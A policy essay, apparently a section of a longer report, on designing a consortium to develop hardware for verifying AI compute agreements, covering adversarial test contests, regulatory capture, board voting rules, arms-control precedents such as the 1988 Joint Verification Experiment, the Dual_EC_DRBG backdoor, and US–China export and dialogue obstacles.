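NIST's public contest for post-quantum encryption is better evidence about open attack. A large quantum computer could break much of the encryption now in use, so in December 2016 NIST invited cryptographers to propose replacements that anyone could examine. Submissions closed in November 2017, and in July 2022, after three rounds of review, NIST chose its first four algorithms and kept four others, including SIKE, for further study (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2025, *Status Report on the Fourth Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization*).

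SIKE failed within weeks. The attack in Castryck and Decru's *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* broke the version with the lowest security level in about an hour, using one core of an ordinary processor. Sutherland's *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (2022) reports about 20 hours for the highest level. The same attack took less than five minutes to solve a smaller puzzle for which Microsoft had offered $50,000. SIKE's designers accepted that it was insecure and advised people to stop using it. SIKE was the second candidate to be broken that year, according to SoS-VO's *Post-quantum Encryption Contender Is Taken Out by Single-Core PC and 1 Hour*.

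The contest worked in that outsiders found the flaw before NIST adopted SIKE as a standard. Castryck and Decru published their code, so others could confirm the result by running it. But SIKE had survived more than four years of review by specialists, and a verification device that survives a six-month contest would have much less evidence in its favour. The attack also relied on a theorem from pure mathematics rather than cryptography, so AIVEC should invite attackers from outside the usual field, such as locksmiths and chip-repair engineers.

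NIST had also prepared for a failure of this kind. Alagic and colleagues explain that it wanted algorithms based on different mathematical problems, so that one discovery would not defeat them all. The four algorithms it had already chosen were unaffected, and in March 2025 it picked another, HQC, from the three unbroken candidates. AIVEC could likewise keep funding at least two methods that are unlikely to fail for the same reason, even if one of them wins every round.

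Verification hardware is harder to open to public testing than an algorithm. Anyone with a computer could test SIKE, but people trying to defeat a sealed enclosure need to have one. To get comparable scrutiny, AIVEC would have to give away sample devices as well as publish the designs.

### What organisers cannot stage

The Institute for Progress accepts that a mock contest is very unlikely to match what the most capable states would do to defeat a real agreement. It sees the contest as a way to give developers quick feedback, not as a substitute for attacks by intelligence agencies. Contestants would have months and a limited budget, whereas a state could start preparing years before it signed an agreement.

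A state also has good reasons to hide its best methods. An intelligence agency that knew how to defeat a network tap would be foolish to reveal the method for $500,000 if it might want to use it later.

Organisers can imitate some kinds of spying. They could warn the teams that one device may arrive with a hidden alteration, and see whether anyone finds it. A volunteer on one team could secretly work for a rival during one round. But no organiser could ethically blackmail a volunteer, and placing an agent in a chip factory years in advance would be very expensive. For these threats, AIVEC would have to rely mainly on the paper review and on advice from people who have investigated real cases.

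Publishing a successful attack would also help cheats until inspectors had replaced the vulnerable devices. After the AI Cyber Challenge, the people handling the real flaws kept the details secret until a repair was ready or the usual 90 days had passed. Inspectors might need much longer to replace thousands of sealed devices by hand. But if AIVEC published nothing, governments would not know which devices to distrust.

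As a compromise, the organisers could immediately announce which device failed, which claim it was meant to check and what the team gave up in order to cheat, but withhold the method until the owners had repaired or removed the device. They could report, for example, that a team hid 3% of its cluster's work for a month and that this slowed its declared jobs by 10%, without explaining how the team hid it.

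### Judging what the contest taught

A perfect record in such a contest would be weaker evidence than it sounds. Four teams playing six rounds each produce 24 results. If half of those involve cheating and a tool catches all 12 cheats, we can be 95% confident only that its detection rate is above 78%. Twelve honest rounds without a false alarm are still consistent with a false-alarm rate of 22%. The real uncertainty is greater, because teams would probably repeat their tricks. A contest of this size could not confirm the 95% detection rate given earlier as an example target, because that would take 59 detections in a row.

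The organisers can measure how good the attackers were by leaving a few known weaknesses in the devices and telling only the judges. If the attackers found only two out of ten, a device that survived them would deserve little trust. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the teams together found 86% of the planted flaws, so anything they failed to break had at least been tested by competent teams.

If a tap fails in the second round, its builders fix it, and it then resists fourth-round attackers who have studied the fix, that is better evidence that it works than a clean record against teams that never seriously tried. AIVEC should also track what cheaters have to sacrifice to succeed, such as training speed. If hiding a training run slowed it by 5% in the first round and by 60% in the last, the tools improved even though some cheating still went undetected.

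Before the first round, AIVEC should publish which results would make it abandon a design, pay for more development or ask an intelligence agency for a harder test. Its donors could then check whether the results changed how it spent their money.

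## Preventing capture by companies, donors or officials

Capture means steering a body towards the interests of those it depends on or is meant to check. For AIVEC, these groups would overlap, because it would borrow machines and staff from the companies whose computing its tools are supposed to check. A contest may show that a device is weak, but AIVEC's board would still decide whether to publish the failure, pay for a repair or lower the target.

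### What counts as capture

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as industry influence on policymakers that results in a policy against the public interest. Suppose an AI company tells AIVEC that a proposed network tap would halve the speed of its training runs. If that is true and AIVEC changes the design, the company has improved the tool. If the company exaggerated to get rid of the tap and AIVEC dropped it, AIVEC has been captured. Without its own engineers and machines, AIVEC might not be able to tell whether the company's claim is true.

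According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), capture is more likely when technology changes quickly, companies know much more than officials, and a few companies hold most of the resources. All three conditions apply to AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that capture can happen without corruption, and that groups whose income AI threatens, such as lawyers and the healthcare industry, would also put pressure on an AI regulator. AIVEC would have to guard against capture by its donors and government partners as well as its corporate members.

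Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts from government, universities, think tanks and a foundation in January and February 2024. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. In 15 interviews, experts named agenda-setting (influencing which problems and solutions officials consider) as a way for companies to influence policy. Lobbying and other advocacy came up in 13, influence over academics in ten and control of information in nine. Most experts feared companies would get weak rules or none, but most did not think companies had already captured US AI policy. The sample was small and not random, and the interviewer showed people a list of mechanisms before asking which ones mattered, which may have affected their answers.

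Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for 27 mechanisms of capture in 100 news articles and counted 249 instances. One mechanism is a consortium setting an industry's practices without involving other interested groups. Two researchers labelled each article separately. They chose the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, so they had to settle many labels by discussion. A quarter of the articles came from the researchers' own collection on the subject, and the rest were Reuters reports from around the time of three AI summits. The list is a useful guide to what a founder should look for, but the counts cannot show how common capture is, as Birhane and colleagues acknowledge.

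### Targets, machines and designs

AIVEC's members could capture it least visibly by choosing targets they already meet. A board of AI developers could spend three years on model identity, where early success is most likely, announce that AIVEC had met all its targets, and leave governments no closer to a pacing agreement. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want rules that match their existing practices, because they avoid new costs while their competitors have to catch up.

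To check whether members are setting themselves easy targets, a funder can ask what share of the targets at least one member could already meet when the board adopted them. Easy targets are sensible at the start, so a high share is a warning sign only if it persists. AIVEC could first try each proposed target on members' existing systems, and reserve half its research budget for targets that nobody can meet yet. The trials would use scarce testbed time, and the harder targets would give AIVEC more failures to report, which might discourage donors.

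Companies that lend hardware could restrict tests without openly forbidding any. Outside assessors of AI models already face this problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) explains that they depend on a developer's goodwill for access to its next model, so they may avoid findings that would put that access at risk. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models can lose access or face legal threats. A red team using a borrowed rack would be in a similar position. Two signs of trouble would be a growing list of tests that lenders had refused or delayed, and a red team that found serious flaws in AIVEC's own machines but none in similar machines on loan.

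*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that developers and evaluators agree on access, security, independence and legal protection before work begins. AIVEC's loan contracts could list the permitted tests and include the lender's promise not to sue the testers. Lenders might still refuse a test, so AIVEC also needs a rule for reporting refusals. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) advises legislators to accept "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that a company cannot pass by withholding information. AIVEC could give that verdict whenever a refused test left a claim in doubt. Some companies would probably lend less on these terms, so AIVEC would have to buy more of its own racks.

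A third danger is that one company's product becomes the reference design, the model that other data centres copy. A chipmaker on AIVEC's board would prefer a verifiable data centre built around its own security features. Even if that product were the best available, every data centre that copied the design would need the same supplier, and a single flaw could affect them all. The warning signs are a specification that names a particular part, relies on one company's patents, or has only one possible bidder.

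To avoid depending on one supplier, AIVEC could specify what a device must do but not how, and require two independent teams to build working versions before it adopts the design. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, has a similar requirement for its most mature standards. As an illustration, a second version of a network tap might cost $2 million and take six months. That would be worthwhile for a device that governments might install in thousands of buildings, but not for an early prototype.

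### Donors, governments and a reason to wait

In the 2024 funding round for on-chip devices, one donor, Jaan Tallinn, planned to provide about two thirds of the $4.1 million. A donor with such a large share can set the agenda without giving instructions or changing anyone's mind, because applicants will propose what they expect the donor to like. Wei and colleagues heard that companies often support people who already agree with them, and a well-meaning donor can do the same.

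Founders should worry if one donor provides most of the money, or if AIVEC funds a donor's favourite project after outside reviewers have rejected it. Capping each donor's share of annual income at 35% would force AIVEC to find at least three donors. A donor willing to cover the whole $8 million annual cash budget given earlier could then provide only $2.8 million, and AIVEC would have to raise the other $5.2 million elsewhere. That might prevent a new organisation from opening, so the cap should probably take effect in the third year.

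A new administration could also change AIVEC's mission, as NIST did with its AI consortium. Early signs would include officials deleting a target without a board vote, or asking to approve results before publication. The best protection is for a private non-profit to hold the money, equipment and test data, and for the government to take part under a contract that either side can end. An elected government is entitled to change its policy and withdraw, but it should not be able to redirect money and equipment that others gave for a different purpose. However, officials may contribute less to a project they cannot control.

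Finally, companies could use AIVEC to delay regulation. A company could tell Congress to wait for the consortium's results before passing a law, then vote as a board member to postpone them. Wei and colleagues report that some of the experts in their study had a similar concern about companies' voluntary safety commitments, but they also note that self-regulation can often be beneficial. The signs would be lobbyists citing AIVEC's unfinished work to argue against a bill, and a completion date that is postponed by another year each year.

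The Institute for Progress itself says that rules within one country may be enforceable today without new technology. AIVEC could publish a yearly statement of which rules governments could already enforce, and how. This would make it harder to use AIVEC as an excuse, but it would annoy some members and involve a technical body in political arguments. The statement would also have to be accurate, because overstating what the tools can do would be as damaging as understating it.

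### Conflicts in the proposals

The Institute's plan gives CAISI conflicting roles. CAISI would co-lead AIVEC and head its prizes, might appoint the judges, and is a suggested contestant in the adversarial grand challenge. If its team did badly, other CAISI officials would have to decide how to report the result. CAISI should therefore choose one role in each contest. For example, it could enter a team that is ineligible for prize money and leave the judging to a non-profit partner.

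A single AI company could suggest a mock agreement, lend the clusters, enter a team and help to lead the body that pays the prizes. It would have an obvious incentive to suggest agreements that its own tools can check. Federal law forbids agencies from favouring a company in return for a donation to a prize, but that rule would not cover clusters lent to a private AIVEC.

Some likely beneficiaries also helped shape the plan. The Institute credits Lucid Computing and others with developing the idea for the grand challenge, and thanks Mauricio Baker of RAND and Milton for their comments. Lucid and Amodo, Milton's company, would be natural candidates for AIVEC's grants, and AIVEC might fund research that Baker has proposed. The Institute discloses all this, and in such a small field it would have been hard to find knowledgeable advisers with nothing to gain.

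Milton is even more open. He writes that he and his colleagues are "talking our own book", but that they chose this work because they think it is vitally important. Three of his suggestions for UK AISI deserve a closer look:

- AISI would review existing pilots, including Amodo's. Amodo would gain credibility, but its pilot needs outside testing.
- AISI's grants would be open to companies as well as to non-profits and universities. Amodo could apply, but excluding companies would exclude some of the few engineers who already build these devices.
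- AISI would ask AI developers which projects they want done first, and base its research agenda on the answers. This would not benefit Amodo especially, but it would let the companies being checked influence what AISI learns to check.

The last suggestion is the most worrying, though not because of Milton's commercial interest. When an interest is disclosed, readers know whom to question, but somebody still has to judge each proposal on its merits. AISI could reduce the problem by asking treaty negotiators and independent researchers the same question and publishing all the answers.

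AIVEC would face the same shortage of disinterested people whenever it awarded grants. If most of the field's few projects applied, hardly any engineers in the field could judge the applications impartially. AIVEC would have to recruit reviewers from computer security, chip design and nuclear inspection. At an illustrative $1,500 a day each, ten reviewers working for five days would cost $75,000 per round, or about 1% of an $8 million annual budget. The bigger drawback is that they would know less about AI hardware and might reject a good but unfamiliar idea.

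The rules also need to define a conflict of interest. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* argues that everybody has beliefs and past experiences, whereas a sponsor's money amplifies one set of interests across a whole field. On that view, a board member who wants AI development to slow down could vote on a network tap, but one who owns shares in the tap's manufacturer could not. *Key Institutional Considerations* warns that political and ideological conflicts also exist, and are harder to identify and contain than financial ones. AIVEC could handle them by appointing people who disagree with each other, since excluding everyone with strong views would leave few people who cared about the subject.

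### What sponsorship does to results

Medicine offers the best evidence of what happens when a company pays for a test of its own product. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 17% to 37%). If 50 of 100 independent studies favoured a drug, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 34% more likely to reach favourable overall conclusions, though Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence for this as low quality.

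Poor methods did not explain the gap. On most standard checks, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, the sponsored studies were as good as the others, and they were better at keeping patients and doctors unaware of who got which treatment. But the sponsored studies' conclusions agreed less often with their results. Part of the gap may arise because companies choose to test products they expect to succeed, but Lundh and colleagues think there is also a bias that the standard checks miss.

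Studies of statins, which lower cholesterol, suggest that sponsorship biases conclusions most where independent researchers disagree. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* found that all 54 company-sponsored studies of whether the drugs were worth their cost reached favourable conclusions, compared with 22 of 35 other studies. Almost all of the difference came from studies of preventing a first heart attack or stroke, where 8 of 19 independent studies were favourable. For patients who already had heart disease, 14 of 16 independent studies were favourable. Independent researchers also disagree about a great deal in AI verification.

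The pattern extends beyond medicines to nutrition research. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) describes an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable result were four to eight times higher when the manufacturer funded the work than when there was no industry funding.

Industry sponsorship is not always linked to more favourable results. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 studies of surgical research, of which five found a link between sponsorship and positive results and six did not. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that sponsored animal experiments reported smaller benefits than independent ones. Yet 18 of the 19 sponsored studies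 drew favourable conclusions, compared with 21 of the 28 independent ones, though this difference could be due to chance.

The sponsors of a verification test may want different results, unlike drug companies, which nearly always want their own drugs to succeed. The manufacturer of a tap wants it to pass, but a rival manufacturer wants it to fail, as does an AI company that would like to tell governments that limits on training are impossible to check. AIVEC therefore has to guard against unfairly harsh tests as well as lenient ones.

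Publishing the test plan may not be enough to prevent bias towards a sponsor. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry support. Results favoured the sponsor in 90% of those with a public protocol and 84% of those without one, so there was no sign that openness reduced the effect, although only 50 trials lacked a public protocol. The source of funding seemed to matter more, with results favouring the sponsor in 92% of trials that industry funded alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. These trials may have differed in other ways, but the figures support having several funders pay for each important test. The conclusions of sponsored trials also often went further than the results, so somebody with no stake in the device should write the conclusions.

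### Votes on a 15-seat board

None of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study thought that companies were then trying to capture AI policy through the structure of institutions, but a consortium's board would give them the opportunity. Suppose AIVEC has 15 board seats: five for AI developers, three for chip and cloud firms, three for officials, two for funders and two for independent members. Industry's eight seats are a simple majority, so the companies could pass any motion even if everyone else opposed it.

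AIVEC could require eight votes to pass a motion, including at least four of the seven from outside industry, so that neither industry nor non-industry members could pass one alone.

| Votes in favour | Simple majority | With four of the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| 8 industry, 0 others | Passes | Fails |
| 8 industry, 3 others | Passes | Fails |
| 4 industry, 4 others | Passes | Passes |
| 1 industry, 7 others | Passes | Passes |
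| 0 industry, 7 others | Fails | Fails |

A drawback of this protection is that a motion can fail with 11 votes out of 15. It also gives the three officials more power, because they need only one ally to block any motion. If a government shutdown kept them away, a motion would need the votes of all four remaining outsiders. The charter could avoid this by requiring a majority of the outsiders present, with a minimum of three.

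The companies would not always vote together, because AI developers compete with one another and a chipmaker may dislike a network tap that developers are happy to install. Their interests are most likely to coincide on how hard the tests are and how soon AIVEC publishes failures, so the extra condition matters most for those votes.

Meeting the condition also depends on who chooses the independent members. If the whole board elects them by simple majority, the companies can fill both seats with allies and then need only two more votes from officials or funders. An outside body, such as a national academy of engineering, should appoint them. A funder or independent member with a large stake in an AI company should count as an industry member.

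To estimate the effect on speed, suppose each member has a 60% chance of supporting a typical motion, independently of the others. The motion passes 79% of the time under a simple majority and 65% of the time with the extra condition. If the board meets monthly and a failed motion has the same chance of passing at each later meeting, the extra condition adds about eight days to the average decision.

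Real boards are less random. If four outsiders firmly oppose a motion, it will never pass, and AIVEC would have to keep paying any engineers waiting for the decision. AIVEC should therefore use the extra condition only for a few important matters: targets, reference designs, publication delays and charter changes. The manager could make ordinary grants and purchases without a vote.

What happens after a deadlock matters as much as the number of votes. If AIVEC needs the board's approval to publish a failed test, the companies' eight members can suppress it by all voting no. If AIVEC must publish unless the board agrees to a delay, the companies also need four outsiders to vote with them. Likewise, if the board cannot agree on new targets, the old ones should stay in force so that work can continue.

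### Could AIVEC do without the companies?

A body that excluded AI companies would avoid many of these conflicts, but it might lack hardware, expertise and a way to get its tools installed. Wei and colleagues consider some industry participation inevitable and desirable, especially where officials need technical knowledge.

Hardware is the weakest part of the argument, at least for early work, because a few donors could pay for the three racks in the earlier budget. AIVEC would still need the companies' help for a trial in a large working data centre.

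AIVEC could hire former employees of AI companies for their expertise, but these employees cannot reveal trade secrets, and their knowledge goes out of date as data centres change. AIVEC would still need regular advice from people who run the newest machines. These advisers could serve on a technical committee without having votes on the board.

Adoption is the best reason to involve the companies. A device is useless if no data centre installs it, and companies that help design it are more likely to accept it. But until a law or treaty requires the device, each company can refuse to install it, so companies do not need a majority on AIVEC's board to protect themselves from an expensive or dangerous one.

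AIVEC therefore needs to involve the companies but does not need to give them control. A founder could ask each company what it would lend in return for a board seat, and what it would lend for only a place on the technical committee. If the difference were one rack, AIVEC could buy the rack itself for $3 million and keep the companies off the board. If every company refused to co-operate without a vote, the 15-seat board with the extra condition would be a reasonable compromise.

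Excluding the companies would still leave AIVEC open to capture by officials or donors. If only the seven outsiders sat on the board, the three officials would need just one ally for a majority. AIVEC would also depend more on its donors, because it would have no hardware on loan.

### The minimum rules for a charter

A charter can make some of the worst abuses difficult, but it cannot remove every kind of influence. Many of Wei and colleagues' experts thought there was little anyone could do about officials' tendency to defer to people with technical prestige. The periods and amounts below are illustrative.

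1. Conflicts. Board members, judges and grant reviewers publish their employers, shareholdings and research funding from the past three years. Nobody votes on a grant, test or design that could benefit them or their employer, and no organisation both judges and enters the same contest. Staff who write a specification wait a year before working for a company that sells the product.
2. Publication. AIVEC publishes every test result within 90 days, including failures and tests that a lender refused. The board may delay details that would help an attacker, but only until a fixed date. Neither a lender nor a government may edit the verdict.
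3. Ownership. A non-profit owns the test data and enough hardware to repeat the most important tests without a lender's permission. Inventors may keep their patents, but they license anything in a reference design to all manufacturers on the same terms.
4. Outside review. Every two years, reviewers who have received no money from AIVEC or its members examine the targets, the grants and the list of refused tests. AIVEC publishes their report in full, and the board replies within 60 days.
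5. Closure. AIVEC closes after five years unless the board renews it, with the votes of at least four of the seven outsiders. An earlier vote follows automatically if AIVEC misses most of its targets two years in a row. It keeps enough money to publish its remaining results, and gives its equipment and data to a university or another non-profit, never to a member.

Someone outside AIVEC must be able to enforce these rules. In the United States, state attorneys general supervise charities, but they rarely intervene in technical disputes. Donors could act faster if their grant agreements included the rules and allowed them to stop paying after a serious breach. The agreements should let an independent arbitrator decide whether a breach has occurred, so that donors cannot use this power to control the agenda.

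## Making the results credible to other governments

A good charter might convince an American donor that AIVEC's tests were honest, but a Chinese engineer would still want to know who had designed each device and what else it could do. A network tap with a hidden function could steal model weights, or help the United States falsify the record of its own data centres. If Chinese officials couldn't rule out a hidden function, they would refuse the tap however well it had done in AIVEC's contests.

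### A fast start or joint work

Because US involvement could reduce trust abroad, the Institute for Progress would ideally have several governments take part in the research, or at least be able to see it. But the institute considers starting quickly more important than gaining international support.

The choice between building alone and building jointly depends on how likely a rival is to accept a finished American device. Suppose, for illustration, that AIVEC could build a tap alone in two years or jointly in three, and that a rejection would add two years for a joint redesign. If *p* is the chance that the rival accepts the American tap, building alone takes 2 + 2(1 − *p*) years on average, which is less than three only if *p* is above one half. But if governments needed something within two years, joint work would be too late whatever *p* is.

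Other parts of the Institute's report make acceptance less likely. It recommends that US intelligence agencies gather information from Chinese regulators, AI executives and company IT systems, and that Congress require AI chips to confirm their location. It also calls for tighter export controls to extend the American lead, in the best case to more than two years. A proposed register of chip sales would support both verification and intelligence work. These measures may be sensible for the United States, but a Chinese official who looked up AIVEC's origins would find them in the same document.

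In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip NVIDIA had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for location tracking. NVIDIA denied that its chips had back doors.

A British body would probably meet less suspicion, but it wouldn't look neutral. UK AISI would get help with attacks from the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency. GCHQ works closely with its American counterpart, the National Security Agency (NSA).

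### Precedents from arms control

Milton calls the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 key to the development and adoption of nuclear verification technology. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it. The Reagan administration suspected the Soviets of exceeding the limit, and the two sides disagreed about how to measure an explosion. The Americans preferred to lower a cable into a hole near the bomb and time how quickly the shock wave crushed the cable, while the Soviets preferred seismographs, which work from far away.

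Each country agreed to let the other measure one explosion at its own test site. Soviet scientists measured a test in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American scientists measured one at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, on 14 September. The experiment took about nine months to arrange after the two leaders agreed to it. In June 1990 the governments signed new rules that allowed both methods, and the treaty came into force that December. By then the Soviet Union had already conducted its last nuclear test, so the new rules were used less than their authors had expected.

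This precedent gives some support to the Institute for Progress's view, because both countries had developed their methods separately for decades (the American work included Project Vela) and co-operated only at the end. But the visitors measured one explosion and left, whereas a network tap would stay for years in a building that holds many secrets.

Between 1988 and 1990, Britain held mock inspections to prepare for a planned ban on chemical weapons. The treaty would let inspectors demand to visit almost any site at short notice. Britain shared its results with the other negotiators. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, lets the host protect unrelated secrets through "managed access", which includes covering equipment, logging off computers and letting inspectors choose a limited number of rooms at random.

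Inspectors could choose rooms in a data centre at random, but logging off the computers would defeat the purpose of the visit. There is also little evidence of how managed access works against a government with something to hide, because no country demanded a short-notice inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention in its first 25 years.

Britain and Norway worked on a problem closer to AIVEC's. From 2007, they studied how inspectors could confirm that a country was dismantling a nuclear warhead without learning how to build one. In their first exercise, in 2009, the Norwegians played the nuclear power, the British played the inspectors, and radioactive cobalt stood in for the warhead's plutonium. A second exercise followed in Britain in 2010. The two countries also designed an information barrier, a radiation detector in a closed box that shows only a green or a red light. The host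 needs to know that the box will not reveal secret information, and the inspector needs to know that its reading is correct. Rivals would need the same assurances about a network tap.

This work produced prototypes and procedures, but no government has used them on a real warhead under a treaty. Britain and Norway are also allies, so their exercises are weak evidence that the United States and China could design a device together.

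The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification is larger. The US State Department and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, launched it in December 2014, and more than 25 countries joined. The members spent the first three years dividing the life of a warhead into 14 steps and working out how to monitor its dismantlement. In 2019 some of them practised an inspection in Jülich, Germany. The partnership has given countries without nuclear weapons some expertise and a shared vocabulary, but it has not led to a treaty. Russia and China attended only as observers in the early years and then stopped. An AI verification consortium led by Washington could also attract many friendly countries without Russia or China, the rivals it most needs.

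Private scientists have sometimes moved faster than governments. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismographs near the Soviet test site. The first was running by July, more than two years before the official experiment there. But the Soviet government made the scientists switch off their instruments during nuclear tests, so the project built trust without verifying much.

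This evidence suggests that AIVEC can build a first prototype before it has a foreign partner. But it should bring in foreign engineers while the design can still change, because in the precedent that most clearly led to a working treaty, each side could test the method it trusted.

### The random-number generator that NIST withdrew

Foreign engineers will remember that in 2006 NIST, CAISI's parent agency, approved Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating the random numbers that encryption needs. The NSA had supplied the design, including two fixed points on a mathematical curve, and gave no convincing account of how it had chosen them.

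At each step the generator multiplies a secret number, *s*, by *Q* to produce its output, and by *P* to produce its next secret number. Somebody who chose the points so that *P* = *dQ*, and kept *d* to themselves, could multiply the output, *sQ*, by *d* to get *dsQ*, which equals *sP*, the next secret number. They could then predict all the later output and read messages that relied on it. The generator drops 16 bits of each output, so they would have to try about 65,000 possibilities, which a computer can do quickly.

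Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out the danger in 2007. They could not show that anyone had *d*, and NIST kept the standard. In September 2013, newspapers reported from leaked documents that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. NIST then advised against using the generator and finished withdrawing it in 2015. Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA had *d*.

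Intruders can also take over a back door. In 2015 Juniper, an American maker of network equipment, found that intruders had altered its firewall software. Researchers showed that the intruders had replaced *Q* with a point of their own. AIVEC's devices would also sit in American data centres, so American officials have a selfish reason not to want a back door in the devices.

The design of Dual_EC_DRBG was public from the start, so publishing a design isn't enough to earn trust. AIVEC should also be able to explain every fixed number in its devices and generate any arbitrary ones by a method outsiders can repeat.

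NIST has since been more open. Its contest for post-quantum encryption accepted entries from anywhere, and Europeans helped design all four of the first winners. China nevertheless invited proposals for its own post-quantum standards in February 2025. It may have done so to support Chinese industry as much as from distrust, but AIVEC shouldn't expect an open process alone to convince Beijing.

### Designing devices for a suspicious buyer

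Buyers of a device with a published design still need to know that the unit they receive matches that design. Britain had this problem with Huawei, the Chinese maker of network equipment and AI chips. In 2010 Huawei opened a centre in Banbury where British security specialists could examine its code. In 2018 the centre's oversight board reported that the specialists could not confirm that the code they had examined was the code running in British networks, because Huawei's software build process did not give repeatable results. AIVEC should therefore require that two teams in different countries can each compile the published code and get identical files.

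Each side could also build its own tap to the shared design, and the operator could put both on the same cable. Anyone falsifying the record would then have to alter both devices. This protects the accuracy of the record but not the prover's secrets, because a rival's device now handles the prover's traffic. The prover would have to control everything that leaves that device. Two taps also fail more often than one. With 1,000 cables and an illustrative failure rate of 1% per tap per year, the operator would have to explain about 20 failures a year, each of which might look like tampering.

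Random selection works well against widespread tampering. Suppose that the prover receives 20 taps from its rival and takes apart ten, chosen at random.

| Altered taps among the 20 | Chance of opening at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 76% |
| 5 | 98% |

If the engineers recognise an alteration only half the time, the 50% in the first row falls to 25%. The prover can reduce the remaining risk by choosing at random where each surviving tap goes, because a single altered tap is much less useful if its maker cannot steer it to the cable that carries model weights.

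Neither side should choose alone which units to open when both depend on the choice. Each can pick a secret number and give the other a digital fingerprint of it. After exchanging fingerprints, they reveal the numbers and use their sum to decide which units to open. If either side picked its number at random, the other could not have steered the result. A side that disliked the outcome might refuse to reveal its number, so the rules should treat a refusal as a failed inspection.

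The two countries could also attack the same device separately and compare their findings. Suppose that an American team finds 12 flaws, a Chinese team finds ten, and six are on both lists. The Americans found six of the ten flaws that the Chinese found, or 60%, so their 12 are probably about 60% of the total. That suggests the device has about 20 flaws, of which the teams have found 16. The true number is likely to be higher, because both teams tend to find the flaws that are easy to spot.

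Either team might keep the most useful flaw it finds secret for later use, as intelligence agencies could in AIVEC's contest. But both countries would rely on the same device to watch each other, so a rival could also find and exploit a flaw that one country kept secret. This gives both countries a reason to report flaws, though a country that expected to cheat first might still hide them.

### What export controls and secrecy rules would block

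Political decisions can undo years of technical inspection. Britain ordered Huawei out of its 5G networks in July 2020, after new US sanctions forced the company to change its chip suppliers. British officials had not found a Chinese back door, but they said they could no longer be confident of managing the security risk.

The newest obstacle for AIVEC is an interim US Commerce Department rule from 16 November 2026. The rule restricts Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips and servers, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Older rules, some of them Chinese, would also hinder joint work.

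| What AIVEC might want to do | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|
| Publish a complete design | Little, because US export rules generally exempt published technology |
| Show unpublished designs to a Chinese engineer in a US laboratory | US law treats this as an export to China, so it may need a licence |
| Let a Chinese company's engineers log in to a testbed | The November rule on remote access |
| Run AI jobs on a Huawei chip | US guidance from May 2025 warned that using Huawei's AI chips could break export rules, although it tolerated tests of a single chip's capabilities |
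| Hear about a flaw found by a Chinese red team | Chinese rules from 2021 forbid passing unpublished flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's supplier |
| Show China the results of attacks by US intelligence agencies | The agencies would probably classify them |

The first row suggests that AIVEC should publish a design before it approaches Chinese engineers, because both sides could then discuss it with much less legal risk. If AIVEC designed a tap, it might also count as the tap's supplier, in which case a Chinese team could report flaws to it. The last obstacle is harder to get around. The most demanding tests would produce evidence that China never sees, so China would have to run its own tests.

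Finding shared hardware is also a problem. NVIDIA's H200, which both countries can own, is still the most advanced chip that China can buy under licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, says China has ordered few H200s because it is trying to develop its own chips. AIVEC would therefore need a clear legal exemption to test Chinese chips properly.

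### The US–China dialogue

The US and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI, so far mostly through trade officials. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that their teams discussed it in September during economic and trade consultations. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led that first round. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, days later, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up a continuing dialogue, which was to meet again by November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

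Neither side has included compute verification in the agendas it has described. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists three topics for November: how to classify AI risks, which incidents to report and how quickly, and how to bring more countries into the discussion. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that Bessent expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. It also quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, who considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

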